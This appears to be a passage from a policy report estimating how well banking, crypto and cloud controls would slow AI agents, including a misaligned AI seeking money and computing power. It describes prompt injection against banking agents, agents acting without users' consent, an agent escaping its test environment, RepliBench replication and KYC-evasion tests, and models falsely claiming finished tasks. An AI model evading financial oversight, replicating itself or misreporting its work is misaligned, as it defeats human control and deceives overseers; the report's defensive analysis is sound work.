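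The report covers two kinds of event that differ a lot in seriousness. Usually, customers had chosen to give an agent their login details, though most banks' rules forbid it. In other cases, agents contacted call centers or took steps that the user didn't seem to have requested. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Mills described an agent that called a bank with a complaint without first consulting the account holder. She added that the agents were not hacking or draining accounts. David Sacks, the White House AI czar, drew the same distinction and said that most of the activity looked like customers sharing their passwords.

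The word "unauthorized" is in dispute. In Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026), a person in the banking industry says that a transaction can't be called unauthorized if the customer shared the credentials. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Gulf News found no confirmed reports of customers losing money in *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, which credits the reports of blocking to Reuters.

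These are nearly all delegated agents, so the reports provide almost no evidence of how many ownerless agents are using bank accounts, but they are more useful on detection. Mills's sources said many banks broadly can't tell whether the user is directing an agent's activity. One executive said their bank struggles to tell agents apart, and to tell an authorized agent from one that has gone rogue and got into an account. The bank would have the same problem with an ownerless agent using somebody else's login.

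Dunya News' banking source, by contrast, says banks typically flag and block transactions when customers have shared their logins with agents. Both accounts could be right if banks recognize popular consumer agents but miss others. Charles Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, receives a daily count of blocked agents and says the number is low because few people use agents for their finances. He may be right, but the count includes only agents that Schwab recognized.

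Monitoring for agent-like behavior would use signals such as the speed of actions, the device and the pattern of payments. Banks already look for automated logins by criminals, so this is a shared control and a bank could extend it within months. The bank would need to update it constantly as agents changed, but could switch off an alert at any time.

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when its targets are rare. Suppose a bank has a million accounts, of which 10,000 are used by customers' own agents and 10 by ownerless agents, and its detector catches 90 percent of agents and wrongly flags 1 percent of humans. It flags about 18,900 accounts, of which 9, or one in 2,100, are used by ownerless agents. If 95 percent of the customers' agents register and the bank sets them aside, it flags about 10,400 accounts and the ratio improves to one in 1,150. Registration therefore helps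 a little with finding agents that will never register, because it leaves fewer other flagged accounts to check. The figures are invented, but in most versions of the example the wrongly flagged humans soon become the main difficulty.

Blocking agents at login follows from monitoring. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* lists what four institutions did or announced in mid-October:

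| Institution | Policy on outside agents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Does not let them log in with customers' credentials | Read-only data through approved connections |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorized agents, including Muse | Is developing connections that cannot move money |
| Citigroup | Does not let them log in or transact | Limited read-only access through approved providers |
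| Wells Fargo | No outright block; new terms from November 24 | Use at the customer's own risk |

Wells Fargo's terms treat every transaction an agent starts as authorized by the customer and disclaim any duty to monitor agents. From January 2027, JPMorgan's agreement will also treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own if the customer gave the agent access. Terms like these shift losses from the bank to the customer but don't stop any payments. They may also weaken monitoring, since a bank that doesn't bear the losses has less reason to look for them. The government hasn't settled who is responsible. Rebekah Jurata, a Treasury nominee, declined to tell senators who should answer for a rogue agent's transfer, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*.

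The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, has made the clearest public case for keeping agents out. It argues that risk management for agents is not yet "sufficiently developed", according to FedScoop. The institute worries mainly about prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads. If the agent has access to an account, a fraudster could use such an attack to empty the account, and the institute doesn't think the models resist these attacks nearly well enough.

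This argument is about criminals hijacking honest customers' agents, so it supports a block whether or not anyone believes in misaligned AI. The block would also stop a misaligned delegated agent from moving money through the bank's website.

Banks also have a commercial reason to block AI agents. National Law Review cites Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo Global Management, who warns that agents could automatically move household money from checking accounts paying about 0.1 percent into alternatives paying 3.3 to 5 percent. One estimate is that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. The security argument could still be correct, but banks' eagerness to block agents isn't good evidence of how dangerous they think agents are.

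A bank can block recognizable agents within weeks and lift the block just as quickly. Many banks would rather replace the block with read-only access, which lets an agent check balances but not make payments. Schwab plans to use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI to other software. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* notes that the standard doesn't make connections read-only by itself, so safety would depend on the permissions Schwab sets.

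American Banker's *Wells Fargo, PNC tell Trustly to stop screen scraping customer data* explains that data companies used to log in with customers' passwords and copy their account information, until banks objected. Banks could put pressure on those companies because they had names, contracts and a business to protect, but they can't do the same to an agent with no owner. Blocking an agent at login also doesn't stop it if it already has a card number, because it can pay a shop without visiting the bank's website.

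### Stablecoin freezes and off-ramps

Denton expects the objection that agents will use cryptocurrency instead. He replies that most meaningful economic activity, such as hiring and procurement, is still tied to the regulated system, and that cryptocurrency users have to convert it at on-ramps and off-ramps. He adds that networks tend to become concentrated whatever their purpose, so exchanges and stablecoin issuers are likely to become control points over time. He concedes that cryptocurrency could stay decentralized enough to need new solutions.

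The claim about issuers is stronger than the claim about off-ramps, because most stablecoins are centrally run but some people who pay in them never cash out. Gong describes tools that would make such payments routine for agents, including x402, a system from the exchange Coinbase that lets an agent pay for data or online services in stablecoins. He expects agent finance to develop first in decentralized finance, where software can already control an address without opening an account.

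An issuer that can freeze tokens sees an address, its balance and its past transfers, but it can't tell from the blockchain whether the holder is human. It needs a tip, which has to arrive while the money is still at the address. There is no channel through which an AI developer or cloud company could report an address and get an answer within hours, but a few large issuers and developers could probably set one up in months. Freezes are easy to reverse, although a business that couldn't pay its bills in the meantime may suffer lasting harm. Bitcoin has no issuer, so nobody can freeze it this way.

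Checks at an off-ramp, where an exchange converts cryptocurrency into ordinary money, reveal more because the exchange knows its customer's identity, the bank account that will receive the money and the blockchain history of the coins. They miss an AI that spends its cryptocurrency directly. Many countries already require these checks, but extending them to the countries that don't enforce them would take years because each government has to act. An exchange can release money it has held faster than a government could withdraw the legal requirement.

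Both controls also catch human thieves and sanctions evaders, which gives governments a reason to improve them regardless of what happens with AI.

### Customer checks by sellers of computing power

A cloud company could check its customers as a bank does, and it can see things a bank can't, such as how much computing power a customer uses, when, and sometimes for what. Denton lists the reasons governments already focus on computing power when regulating AI training: it can be detected, withheld and measured, and its supply chain is concentrated. These features also help with controlling an AI after training, because it still needs computing power to run.

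Requiring sellers to identify their customers, and letting them refuse service, covers two gaps in the other controls, because it applies when the customer pays in bitcoin and can apply even when the money was obtained legally. In the worked example of an AI outside a laboratory, c was 0.75 because a quarter of the spending went to sellers who kept the bitcoin. If this control covered all those sellers, c would rise to 1. If only half of that spending went to sellers who complied, c would be about 0.88.

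The second figure is more realistic because the sellers who ask few questions now are the least likely to obey a new rule. The checks would also miss stolen computing power, privately owned chips, and an AI running on its developer's own machines. A customer who rents on behalf of an AI would pass, at least until the usage looked odd.

A large cloud company could tighten its checks within months, and it can restore a suspended account in minutes. A rule for the whole industry takes longer. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers, but not their domestic ones. Better checks are a shared control because they would also make it harder for criminals to rent servers for fraud and hacking.

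### Emergency powers to cut agents off

Denton's last tool is a power to deny agents service in a crisis, which he compares to a kill switch. A regulator or central bank would give the order, and banks, card networks and stablecoin issuers would carry it out.

The authority has to specify which accounts or agents the order covers. It could name particular accounts if investigators had found them. It could name every agent that runs on one model, which would require a registry that recorded the model. Or it could cut off all known agents, which would stop much legitimate business and still miss agents that banks mistake for people. The power is most useful when a widely used model turns out to be dangerous and most of its users are honest and registered, and least useful against a single hidden agent with no owner.

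Existing law may not give US regulators clear authority over an agent that no bank runs, and new legislation could take a year or more. Banks can prepare sooner. Mills reports that they are doing "day after" planning so that they can quickly secure accounts or restore customers' access after an incident. Restoring access is easier than dealing with the other effects of a shutdown, such as employees being paid late because an agent did not run payroll.

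### Rules about banks' own AI

News about banks and AI often mixes these controls with rules for AI that banks use themselves. Discussions of both use some of the same terms, such as "kill switch", so readers can easily count the same protection twice.

OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on November 4, belongs to the second group. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and the framework helps examiners evaluate how banks use AI in their ordinary business. National Law Review describes 16 components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Examiners can ask whether a bank limits what its agents can do, keeps records detailed enough to reconstruct their actions, and can suspend them. The framework creates no new requirements and doesn't tell a bank how to recognize a customer's agent or one without an owner.

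It does fill a gap, because the agencies' April 2026 guidance on managing risks from models explicitly left out generative and agentic AI, as Guda and colleagues point out. By June, examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve were already asking banks how they used AI in lending, KYC checks and sanctions screening, and whether they had kill switches, according to The Daily Record (2026).

The Financial Stability Board, an international body that sets standards for financial regulators, proposed non-binding "sound practices" on June 10, 2026, with comments open until July 22. Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that the board wants firms to set boundaries for their AI agents and require human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain size. The board also suggested adapting personnel controls to treat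 agents as "synthetic employees".

Banks have their own reasons to restrict AI agents. After the attack on Hugging Face, several banks separated their agents from critical systems, limited how long an agent can keep working and removed agents' access to passwords, according to Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*. Guda and colleagues found a need for such limits in their own deployment, where agents had far broader permissions than their tasks required.

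Rules for banks' own AI matter because a misaligned agent inside a bank might be able to move money without passing any customer check, and because the other controls depend on the bank's systems being sound. If an AI screens customers or reviews alerts, a fault in it weakens the check for everyone. The rules don't stop an outside AI from opening an account or spending money. They therefore protect e, the fraction of harm that a control averts, and leave c almost unchanged.

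For outsiders' AI, the ten controls compare as follows.

| Control | Who operates it | Rough time to build | Can it be undone? | Shared or AI-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger identity checks | Banks, payment companies, exchanges | Months; years for a national scheme | Yes, but collected data may remain | Shared |
| Verified company ownership | Company registries, banks | Two years or more | Yes, by changing the rule | Shared |
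| Registration of agents and wallets | Regulators, industry bodies or blockchain registries | One to two years if voluntary; longer if mandatory | Yes, unless sellers rely on it | AI-specific |
| Spending caps and purpose limits | Banks, card issuers, wallet providers | Minutes for one account; over a year for a legal duty | Yes, by changing a setting | AI-specific |
| Monitoring for agent-like behavior | Banks, payment companies | Months, then constant updating | Yes | Shared |
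| Blocking outside agents at login | Banks, brokers | Weeks | Yes | AI-specific |
| Freezing stablecoins | Issuers | Ability exists; months for a fast reporting channel | Usually | Shared |
| Checks at off-ramps | Exchanges | Exist in many countries; years to close gaps | A hold, quickly; a legal duty, slowly | Shared |
| Customer checks by sellers of computing power | Cloud companies | Months for large firms; years across the industry | Yes, by restoring the account | Shared |
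| Emergency powers to cut off agents | Regulators or central banks, through payment firms | Months for plans; a year or more for new powers | Access, yes; missed payments, no | AI-specific |

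## Measure what the controls achieve against human criminals

Six of the ten controls also work against human criminals, who have had decades to test some of them. The controls' record against those criminals provides B, the benefit against them, and a starting value for e, the fraction of harm averted. A few narrow uses of payment controls have done far better than AML as a whole. The figure critics often cite as evidence that AML fails, that the authorities take less than 1 percent of criminal money, is less reliable than it looks.

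### The share of criminal money that the authorities take

One of the best-known estimates comes from *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking*, which Pietschmann and Walker (2011) wrote for the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. They pooled earlier studies and concluded that crime earned about $2.1 trillion in 2009, of which about $1.6 trillion was available for laundering through the financial system. According to the US State Department data they used, 38 of the 62 countries examined had together seized about $3.1 billion, or 0.2 percent of the $1.6 trillion.

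Both numbers are uncertain. The estimate of laundered money ranges from $1.2 trillion to $2.3 trillion, which puts the rate between 0.13 and 0.26 percent. The $3.1 billion could also be much too low, because it includes nothing from the other 24 countries and more than 80 percent of it came from North America. Other regions may seize very little, or they may not count what they seize. The report's preface makes only the safer claim that the rate is below 1 percent.

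Pietschmann and Walker compare this with drug seizures. The authorities seize more than 20 percent of the world's illicit opiates and more than 40 percent of its cocaine, so either launderers are much smarter than traffickers or something is wrong with the controls. They mostly blame countries for not applying rules that already exist. But cocaine is also easier to recognize than criminal money, which looks like any other money in a bank account until someone proves where it came from.

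Europol's *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016) estimates a rate about ten times higher. Europol, the EU's police agency, asked national asset recovery offices what they had frozen and confiscated between 2010 and 2014. Of the 28 member states, 25 replied and 21 gave figures. Europol scaled these up to an EU total of €2.4 billion frozen each year and €1.2 billion finally confiscated. It compared them with a separate estimate that illicit markets in the EU earn €110 billion a year, which gives 2.2 percent frozen and 1.1 percent confiscated.

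That €110 billion is about 0.9 percent of the EU's GDP, whereas Pietschmann and Walker put criminal proceeds at 3.6 percent of GDP worldwide. If that ratio held in the EU, Europol's freezing rate would drop to 0.5 percent.

Europol's treatment of outliers matters even more. It left the highest and lowest figures out of each year's average. The highest was never below €4.4 billion, and in 2010 it was €9.1 billion, so a single office reported freezing more than Europol estimated for the whole EU. The highest figure alone would be between 4 and 8 percent of the €110 billion. Europol may have been right to drop such extreme figures, which may reflect generous valuations of land or companies, but leaving them out changes the result severalfold.

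Recent figures are similar. The University of Luxembourg, summarizing Europol's threat assessment *EU SOCTA 2025* (2025), puts the EU's recovery rate at around 2 percent.

Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) gives the bleakest estimate, that criminals may keep up to 99.95 percent of their proceeds. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes his calculation that the authorities intercept about $3 billion of $3 trillion a year, or 0.1 percent. The amount seized is almost the same as in the UN report, so Pol's rate shouldn't count as independent confirmation. He also warns that the data are poorly validated and that his findings cannot be definitive.

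The blog is less careful and concludes that governments should scrap the main AML laws instead of fixing them. A low seizure rate alone can't support that conclusion, because the laws might prevent crimes or help solve them even if authorities seize little.

Europol's percentages need one more adjustment before we can use them to estimate e. Criminals spend some of their money without laundering it, and banks couldn't have stopped that part. In Pietschmann and Walker's model of the cocaine market, 92 percent of wholesale profits are available for laundering but only 46 percent of retail profits, because retail dealers live on the rest. The formula already accounts for this unlaundered money in c, the share that crosses a controllable point, so e should exclude it. If about three-quarters of criminal proceeds reach the financial system, as the UN totals imply, Europol's 2.2 percent becomes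 2.9 percent of the money that the controls could have stopped.

### The case for AML, and what would test it

In *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, Nazzari and Reuter (2025) review research on seizures and other outcomes. They find no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming more difficult or expensive, which reflects worse on anti-money-laundering controls than a low seizure rate does. They blame the governments that pushed for the system but left out critical parts of it, the major banks that repeatedly broke the rules, and weak supervision.

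Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) reports from the review that the United States never brought lawyers and real estate professionals fully into the anti-money-laundering system. It also reports that regulators have fined almost every large American and western European bank, often in cases that involved the board, but that large fines seem to have had no effect on banks' share prices, or a slightly positive one. A launderer can be a profitable customer, so a bank has a reason not to investigate too closely.

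Some of this failure comes from controls that nobody properly applied, so better enforcement could raise e. But planners shouldn't count on much improvement, because governments have already had more than thirty years to enforce these rules. They should expect banks and regulators to treat a new control in much the same way.

Defenders of AML reply that its main purpose is to support criminal investigations, not to seize money. Despite their low numbers, Pietschmann and Walker write that AML measures exist mainly to let investigators follow the money, detect the underlying crimes and break up the groups behind them. Judge and Kashyap (2024) call the US system's role in law enforcement pivotal. Nazzari and Reuter agree and, according to the Global Anticorruption Blog, cite American findings that suspicious activity reports often support cases against drug traffickers and human smugglers by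 adding details or corroborating other evidence.

However, investigators can only use the reports they read. Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard (2025), in *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance*, note that Danish firms filed more than 80,000 reports of suspicious activity in 2023 and that fewer than half received any follow-up. The others may still help if a name in them comes up again years later.

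Deterrence is harder to observe. Someone who gives up on a fraud because he can't think of a safe way to collect the money doesn't appear in any statistic. The closest measure is the price of laundering, since launderers should charge more when their work gets riskier. Axelsen and colleagues, citing a news report, put the cost to criminals at just 3 percent.

Even a 3 percent fee on $1.6 trillion would come to $48 billion, more than 15 times the $3.1 billion that governments seized. The comparison applies a recent fee to flows from 2009, and part of the fee pays for services that criminals would want anyway, such as moving cash abroad. Still, it shows that counting only seizures could miss most of the burden on criminals. That burden is nevertheless light, because a dealer who pays 3 percent in fees and expects to lose another 2 percent to the authorities keeps 95 cents of every dollar.

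Better data could show which side is closer to the truth:

- **Laundering fees.** Undercover operations and captured account books could show what launderers charge before and after a country tightens its rules. If AML works as its defenders claim, fees should rise and stay up.
- **The role of reports in prosecutions.** Researchers could take a random sample of cases and record whether a bank's report started the investigation, merely supported it or played no part.
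- **Crime rates.** Countries adopted the rules at different times, so researchers could compare profit-driven crime in early and late adopters. Displacement across borders would complicate this.
- **Random checks of accounts.** Banks mostly investigate what their software flags, so they don't know how much they miss. Thorough checks of a random sample would give an estimate.

Data on the fees launderers charge would be the most useful for financial defenses against AI, because an AI that needs laundering services would face the same prices. Almost nobody has collected such data systematically. In *Money Laundering*, Levi and Reuter (2006) wrote that researchers had only anecdotes about how the anti-money-laundering (AML) system affected laundering methods and prices. Pol complains that AML has had no measurable goals for reducing crime since it began around 1990, and that the "effectiveness"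 ratings introduced in 2014 don't measure its effect on crime.

### Spam merchants and their banks

In one well-documented case, pressure on payments seriously damaged an illegal business. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) studied everything that a business advertised by spam email needs to make a sale. Over three months in 2010, they followed nearly a billion web addresses from spam messages, then placed more than 100 test orders for medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software.

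Each completed purchase identified the acquiring bank, which takes card payments on a shop's behalf. Spammers used many web addresses and hosting companies, but three banks handled the payments for more than 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in the study. The researchers proposed that the banks issuing cards to Western customers refuse certain payments to those acquiring banks.

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), a follow-up study, examined what happened when brand owners put pressure on the banks that processed payments for counterfeit medicine and software. It covers two years of sales, during which some brand owners began making their own test purchases. They identified the acquiring bank from the payment and complained to Visa or Mastercard. The card network passed the complaint to the bank, which had to investigate and could face penalties if it kept serving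 an illegal seller. The bank usually closed the merchant's account.

This hurt the sellers badly. One member of an underground forum complained that Visa was "burning us with napalm". Sellers of counterfeit software suffered most because the brand owner kept up the pressure, and several lost the ability to take cards or gave up. Pharmacies faced less consistent pressure and more of them survived, though with lost sales and higher costs.

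The small number of banks mattered because sellers couldn't replace them quickly. A spammer could register a new web address in minutes for a few dollars, but a new merchant account took days or weeks, because a bank and usually a payment processor had to approve the business, and few banks wanted such customers. When an account was closed, the seller could also lose money the bank was holding back to cover refunds. Sellers also couldn't easily stop taking cards, since most of their customers were ordinary people who had no other convenient way to pay a stranger abroad.

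The incentives were also better than in AML. A software company that loses sales to counterfeits has a reason to keep paying for test purchases. It can show the card network a specific illegal sale, so nobody has to find a suspicious pattern among millions of legal payments. The card network can then discipline the bank, which stands to lose more than it earns from one bad customer.

Because these studies are observational, the researchers couldn't see what would have happened without the complaints. The sellers also adapted, for example by becoming more wary of test buyers, so the pressure worked for as long as somebody kept applying it. It targeted the sellers' income, which came from thousands of strangers paying by card. It would be most relevant to an AI that earned its money the same way.

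### Fast action on a known payment

Fraud teams also have a control that works when it has a specific target. When a victim quickly reports a fraudulent transfer, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center can ask the receiving bank to hold the money. In 2024 the center tried this in about 3,000 cases involving $848 million, and banks held $562 million, or 66 percent.

That 66 percent is several hundred times the UN report's interception rate, but the cases are a favorable sample. In each one, somebody had noticed the fraud, knew where the money had gone and reported it soon enough for the FBI to try to hold it. The amount held was about 3 percent of the $16.6 billion in losses that people reported to the center that year. Most of the difference between 66 percent and 3 percent therefore comes from cases in which the FBI had no chance to act.

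Banks can also do well when they bear the loss themselves. British banks generally have to refund customers for unauthorized payments, so stopping this fraud saves them money directly, while stopping money laundering does not. UK Finance, their trade body, reported that its members stopped £1.45 billion of unauthorized fraud in 2024, while criminals stole £722 million. On those figures, the banks stopped 67 percent of what criminals attempted. However, the figures come from the banks themselves, and a criminal who tries again after a blocked payment can add to the prevented total twice.

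### Displacement after sanctions on Garantex

A control can stop a payment and still achieve little if criminals switch to another payment system, country or method. In April 2022, for example, the US Treasury sanctioned Garantex, a cryptocurrency exchange operating mainly from Russia, for serving ransomware groups and illegal online markets. The sanctions made it illegal for American individuals and companies to deal with Garantex, but the exchange stayed open for almost three more years.

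Tougher measures followed in March 2025, when the US Secret Service, working with German and Finnish authorities, took over the websites of the cryptocurrency exchange Garantex and froze more than $26 million. Tether, the company behind the largest stablecoin, also froze tokens held in Garantex's wallets, and the exchange suspended its services. US prosecutors said Garantex had processed at least $96 billion in cryptocurrency transactions since 2019.

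Garantex's customers could soon use another exchange, Grinex, which the Treasury said Garantex's employees had created to evade the sanctions. When the Treasury sanctioned Grinex in August 2025, it said the exchange had already handled billions of dollars' worth of cryptocurrency.

The 2022 listing did not close the exchange, but the seizures and freeze in 2025 closed it almost at once. Their gross effect was therefore large, although much of the business moved to the successor within months. If d is the share of blocked activity that moves elsewhere, the lasting effect is the gross effect multiplied by (1 − d). For example, if an action shuts down half of an illegal trade and 80 percent of that half reappears elsewhere, the lasting reduction is 10 percent of the original trade.

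Nobody has measured d precisely for Garantex. The public figures don't show how many Garantex customers moved to Grinex or to exchanges that check identities properly. The interruption also had some value, since criminals with money on Garantex in March 2025 couldn't use that money while it was frozen.

The spam sellers had more trouble finding a replacement because they depended on Visa and Mastercard, and any new bank had to follow the same two networks' rules. Grinex didn't need a comparable company's approval to open. Asking who would have to approve a replacement can therefore help in estimating displacement for a new control.

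North Korea's record is even less encouraging. Arnold (2026), in *Algorithms of Evasion*, a paper for the British defense think tank RUSI, notes that a UN panel documented hundreds of cases in which North Korea successfully evaded sanctions between 2009 and 2024. The country is a better model of a patient and capable opponent than a seller of fake watches, because it has years to spare and people willing to act for it abroad.

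### Starting values for e

The table gives starting ranges for e based on this record. The ranges are judgments, because e is a fraction of harm, while every source measures money, accounts or payments. Each range applies to harm that depends on money crossing a controllable point, and allows for displacement.

| Use of the control | Starting range for e against human criminals | What would move it up |
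|---|---|---|
| General AML monitoring and confiscation | 1 to 5 percent | Evidence that tighter rules raise laundering fees |
| Sanctions on a single exchange | 2 to 15 percent | Successors that need approval from a company that obeys sanctions |
| Fast freeze, counting all cases | 2 to 10 percent | More payments reported within hours |
| Fast freeze, counting only payments reported in time | 40 to 70 percent | Cooperation from banks in more countries |
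| Sustained pressure on a few acquiring banks | 20 to 60 percent | Fewer alternative ways to take payment |

The range for general monitoring is slightly above the seizure rates because the reports clearly help some investigations. Somebody who believes that AML deters a lot of crime could defend 10 percent or more, but nobody has measured that effect.

The rates in the two rows for fast freezes multiply. If victims or investigators report 10 percent of harmful payments in time, and the bank holds the money in 60 percent of those cases, e is 6 percent. Doubling the share reported in time would raise e to 12 percent, while a perfect response by the bank would raise it only to 10 percent. Investment in a fast freeze should therefore go first to finding and reporting harmful payments.

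These values still need adjusting for the ways in which an AI differs from a human launderer.

### AI-assisted crime and the losses that B can count

B is easier to estimate than e, because human criminals already exist. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center for 2024, a third more than in 2023 and about four times the 2020 total. The true total is probably higher, because this figure excludes losses that victims reported only to another agency or to nobody.

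AI could push it up further. In May 2026 AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, warned that criminals were increasingly using AI to invent identities, forge documents and disguise the proceeds of scams. PYMNTS's *Australia Warns That AI Could Accelerate Financial Crime* (2026) quotes AUSTRAC's chief executive, Brendan Thomas, as saying that technology is sometimes automating laundering work that people used to do. The article also mentions an FATF finding that stablecoins have become the cryptocurrency most used in illicit transactions, which increases the potential B of stablecoin freezes.

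Arnold finds that AI has so far made sanctions evasion faster and larger without changing its basic types. Evaders still need intermediaries, secretive jurisdictions and opaque companies, so controls aimed at those remain useful. But Arnold expects AI agents to take over more of the work, which would make targeting the people in a network less effective. His recommendations include customer checks by cloud companies, one of the six shared controls.

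Arnold relied on interviews, official reports and existing literature, and his forecasts assume that AI use keeps growing. His main findings and the AUSTRAC statements in PYMNTS are a good reason to expect B to grow, but neither includes a figure for the losses that AI causes or an estimate of how much B will grow.

PYMNTS also quotes Madhu Nadig, a co-founder of the compliance software company Flagright, as saying that alerts are growing faster than the teams that review them. His company sells a product for this problem, but the mechanism is plausible. If AI doubles the number of forged applications and a bank keeps the same staff, each alert gets half as much attention, so a check may work less well than it did last year.

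### A worked value for B

B should include only the losses that would occur without the extra investment but not with it. It is easy to overstate B by crediting a new control with all the fraud it blocks. Banks already spend money on fraud prevention, and many would buy a good new tool without encouragement.

A program might subsidize better detection of fake identities when people open accounts. Apart from the FBI total, the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 20 percent of reported losses depend on an account in a false name, and that the new check would stop 30 percent of those losses. Suppose also that half of the fraud it stops moves to other methods, such as accounts that real people lend to criminals, and that banks responsible for two-thirds of the remaining benefit would have bought the check without the subsidy.

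| Step | Share kept | Annual losses still counted |
|---|---|---|
| Losses reported to the FBI's center, 2024 | – | $16.6 billion |
| Losses that need an account in a false name | 20 percent | $3.3 billion |
| Losses that the new check stops | 30 percent | $1.0 billion |
| Fraud that doesn't move elsewhere | 50 percent | $500 million |
| Benefit at banks that wouldn't have bought it | One-third | $166 million |

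B is then about $166 million a year, or 1 percent of reported losses. A vendor could truthfully advertise that the check stops $1 billion of fraud a year, which is six times B.

The benefit also lasts only until the remaining banks would have bought the check anyway. If they would have done so after three years, the program's total benefit is about $500 million before discounting, however long the check stays in use. The matching cost is the spending that the program adds, so money that the other banks would have spent anyway belongs in neither B nor C.

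The two assumptions that deserve the most scrutiny are how much of the blocked fraud moves elsewhere and how much of the benefit is at banks that wouldn't have bought the check. If 20 percent of the fraud moves and 60 percent of the benefit is at such banks, B rises to about $480 million a year. If 80 percent moves and 10 percent of the benefit is at such banks, B falls to about $20 million.

Growth in AI-assisted fraud matters less over so short a period. If losses grew by 20 percent a year, the three-year total would be about $600 million instead of about $500 million. So a funder would learn more by asking banks what they already plan to buy than by commissioning another forecast of AI fraud.

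This example counts each dollar a victim loses as a dollar of harm. Pietschmann and Walker point out that theft is, in strict economic terms, mostly a transfer from the victim to the thief, but a government will usually count the victim's loss in full. They estimate that drug use, by contrast, costs society about twice what organized crime earns from it. But seizing a dealer's profits doesn't undo the harm to people who have already bought the drugs, so the control's benefit comes only from the later sales it prevents.

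Values of B for separate controls can't be added. If identity checks and better monitoring would each stop 30 percent of a certain fraud, and they work independently, together they stop 51 percent rather than 60, because some of the fraud would be stopped by either one. The overlap is larger if both rely on the same signals. The estimate for whichever control is added second should count only the additional fraud it stops.

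Blocking outside agents at login is the only AI-specific control that might have a sizable B, because it could stop thefts through hijacked agents. Without confirmed reports of such losses, any large figure for this benefit would be a forecast.

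## Estimate how far the controls would slow an AI

Against human criminals, general AML monitoring probably averts 1 to 5 percent of the harm that depends on money crossing a controllable point. A misaligned AI lacks some of the weaknesses that help police catch people, but it has handicaps that human launderers don't. Researchers have measured several of the relevant abilities, but nearly always in simulation, so any adjustment to the starting values for e has to be rough.

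### Human weaknesses and machine handicaps

A criminal group never has enough people it can trust, because any courier, accountant or front person may steal the money or talk to the police. An AI can give much of this work to copies of itself, which presumably have less reason to betray it. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face without anyone recruiting them. But where a bank or company registry requires a person, the AI needs human associates, whom it can never meet in person.

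A launderer may also turn down a job because he is afraid of prison. An AI has no such fear, so AML can't deter it and can work against it directly only by detecting and removing its money. The people it pays can still go to prison, so AML deters them to some extent.

Slow paperwork limits an AI less than it limits a human. An AI can't make a bank decide faster, but it can prepare hundreds of applications at once, and some payment systems need no application for each purchase. Mao and colleagues describe new systems that let AI agents pay for online services as they use them. One of these, the Machine Payments Protocol from the payment company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo, is live, though most of its rivals are drafts or early deployments.

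An AI's most obvious handicap is its lack of a legal identity. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper about AI agents that would pay for their own operation, predicts that they would have serious trouble getting bank accounts for this reason. They would therefore depend on being able to buy language model access and cloud computing with cryptocurrency.

An AI also has no physical presence, so it must find a person to visit a branch, collect a card from a mailbox or carry cash.

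Rent for computing is a harsher constraint. A criminal whose accounts are frozen can live cheaply for a year and start again. The AI in the earlier example owes about $4,600 a day for each copy, and a copy stops running when the compute provider cuts it off. The AI could store its files cheaply and wait, but something would have to restart it. The provider can also see activity that a bank can't. When Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged the agent ROME, the alerts included traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining, according to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*.

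Finally, copies of one model probably write, plan and fail in similar ways. A bank that caught one copy could search its other accounts for the same pattern and might find many more that copies control. But honest agents running on the same model would share the pattern, and more of them are handling money. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* classified more than 1,000 public tools that connect agents to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new tools increasingly let an agent carry out transactions instead of only reading data.

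These differences mostly help defenders early on, when an AI has rent to pay, little money and few copies, but they help the AI more once it has savings and willing human helpers.

### What RepliBench measured

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* divides replication into four abilities: getting a model's weights, installing a copy on new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping access to those machines. It tests these abilities with 20 families of tasks. In one, the model has to sign up for a cloud account. In another, it has to get an invented person past a simple KYC check. Where possible, the tasks use simulated versions of outside services such as payment processors and cloud providers.

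In results from the second quarter of 2025, the best of seven models scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of 9. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds in about 7 percent of them scores 50 percent. Failed attempts have no consequences in a test, but failed applications to a real bank leave a record.

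The models were good at using cloud companies' websites and handling cryptocurrency transactions, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. Every model failed the KYC check. The institute concluded that the models would face significant barriers in the traditional financial system without human help. But it expected scores on the check to improve substantially, because better image generators had come out since the test. The result is for models from early 2025 and may not hold for later ones.

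The institute's later trends report covers 11 of the 20 families. The best model from early 2023 succeeded on these less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60 percent. They did best at obtaining computing power and money, and worst at installing copies and keeping access. The combined score doesn't show how the newer models handled the identity check, and it predates the models of 2026.

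Success on separate tasks also overstates the chance of completing all of them. If each of four stages succeeds 60 percent of the time, all four succeed only 13 percent of the time. On the other hand, RepliBench's scores may understate what some of the tested models could do, because these models claimed to have finished tasks they hadn't attempted or refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated.

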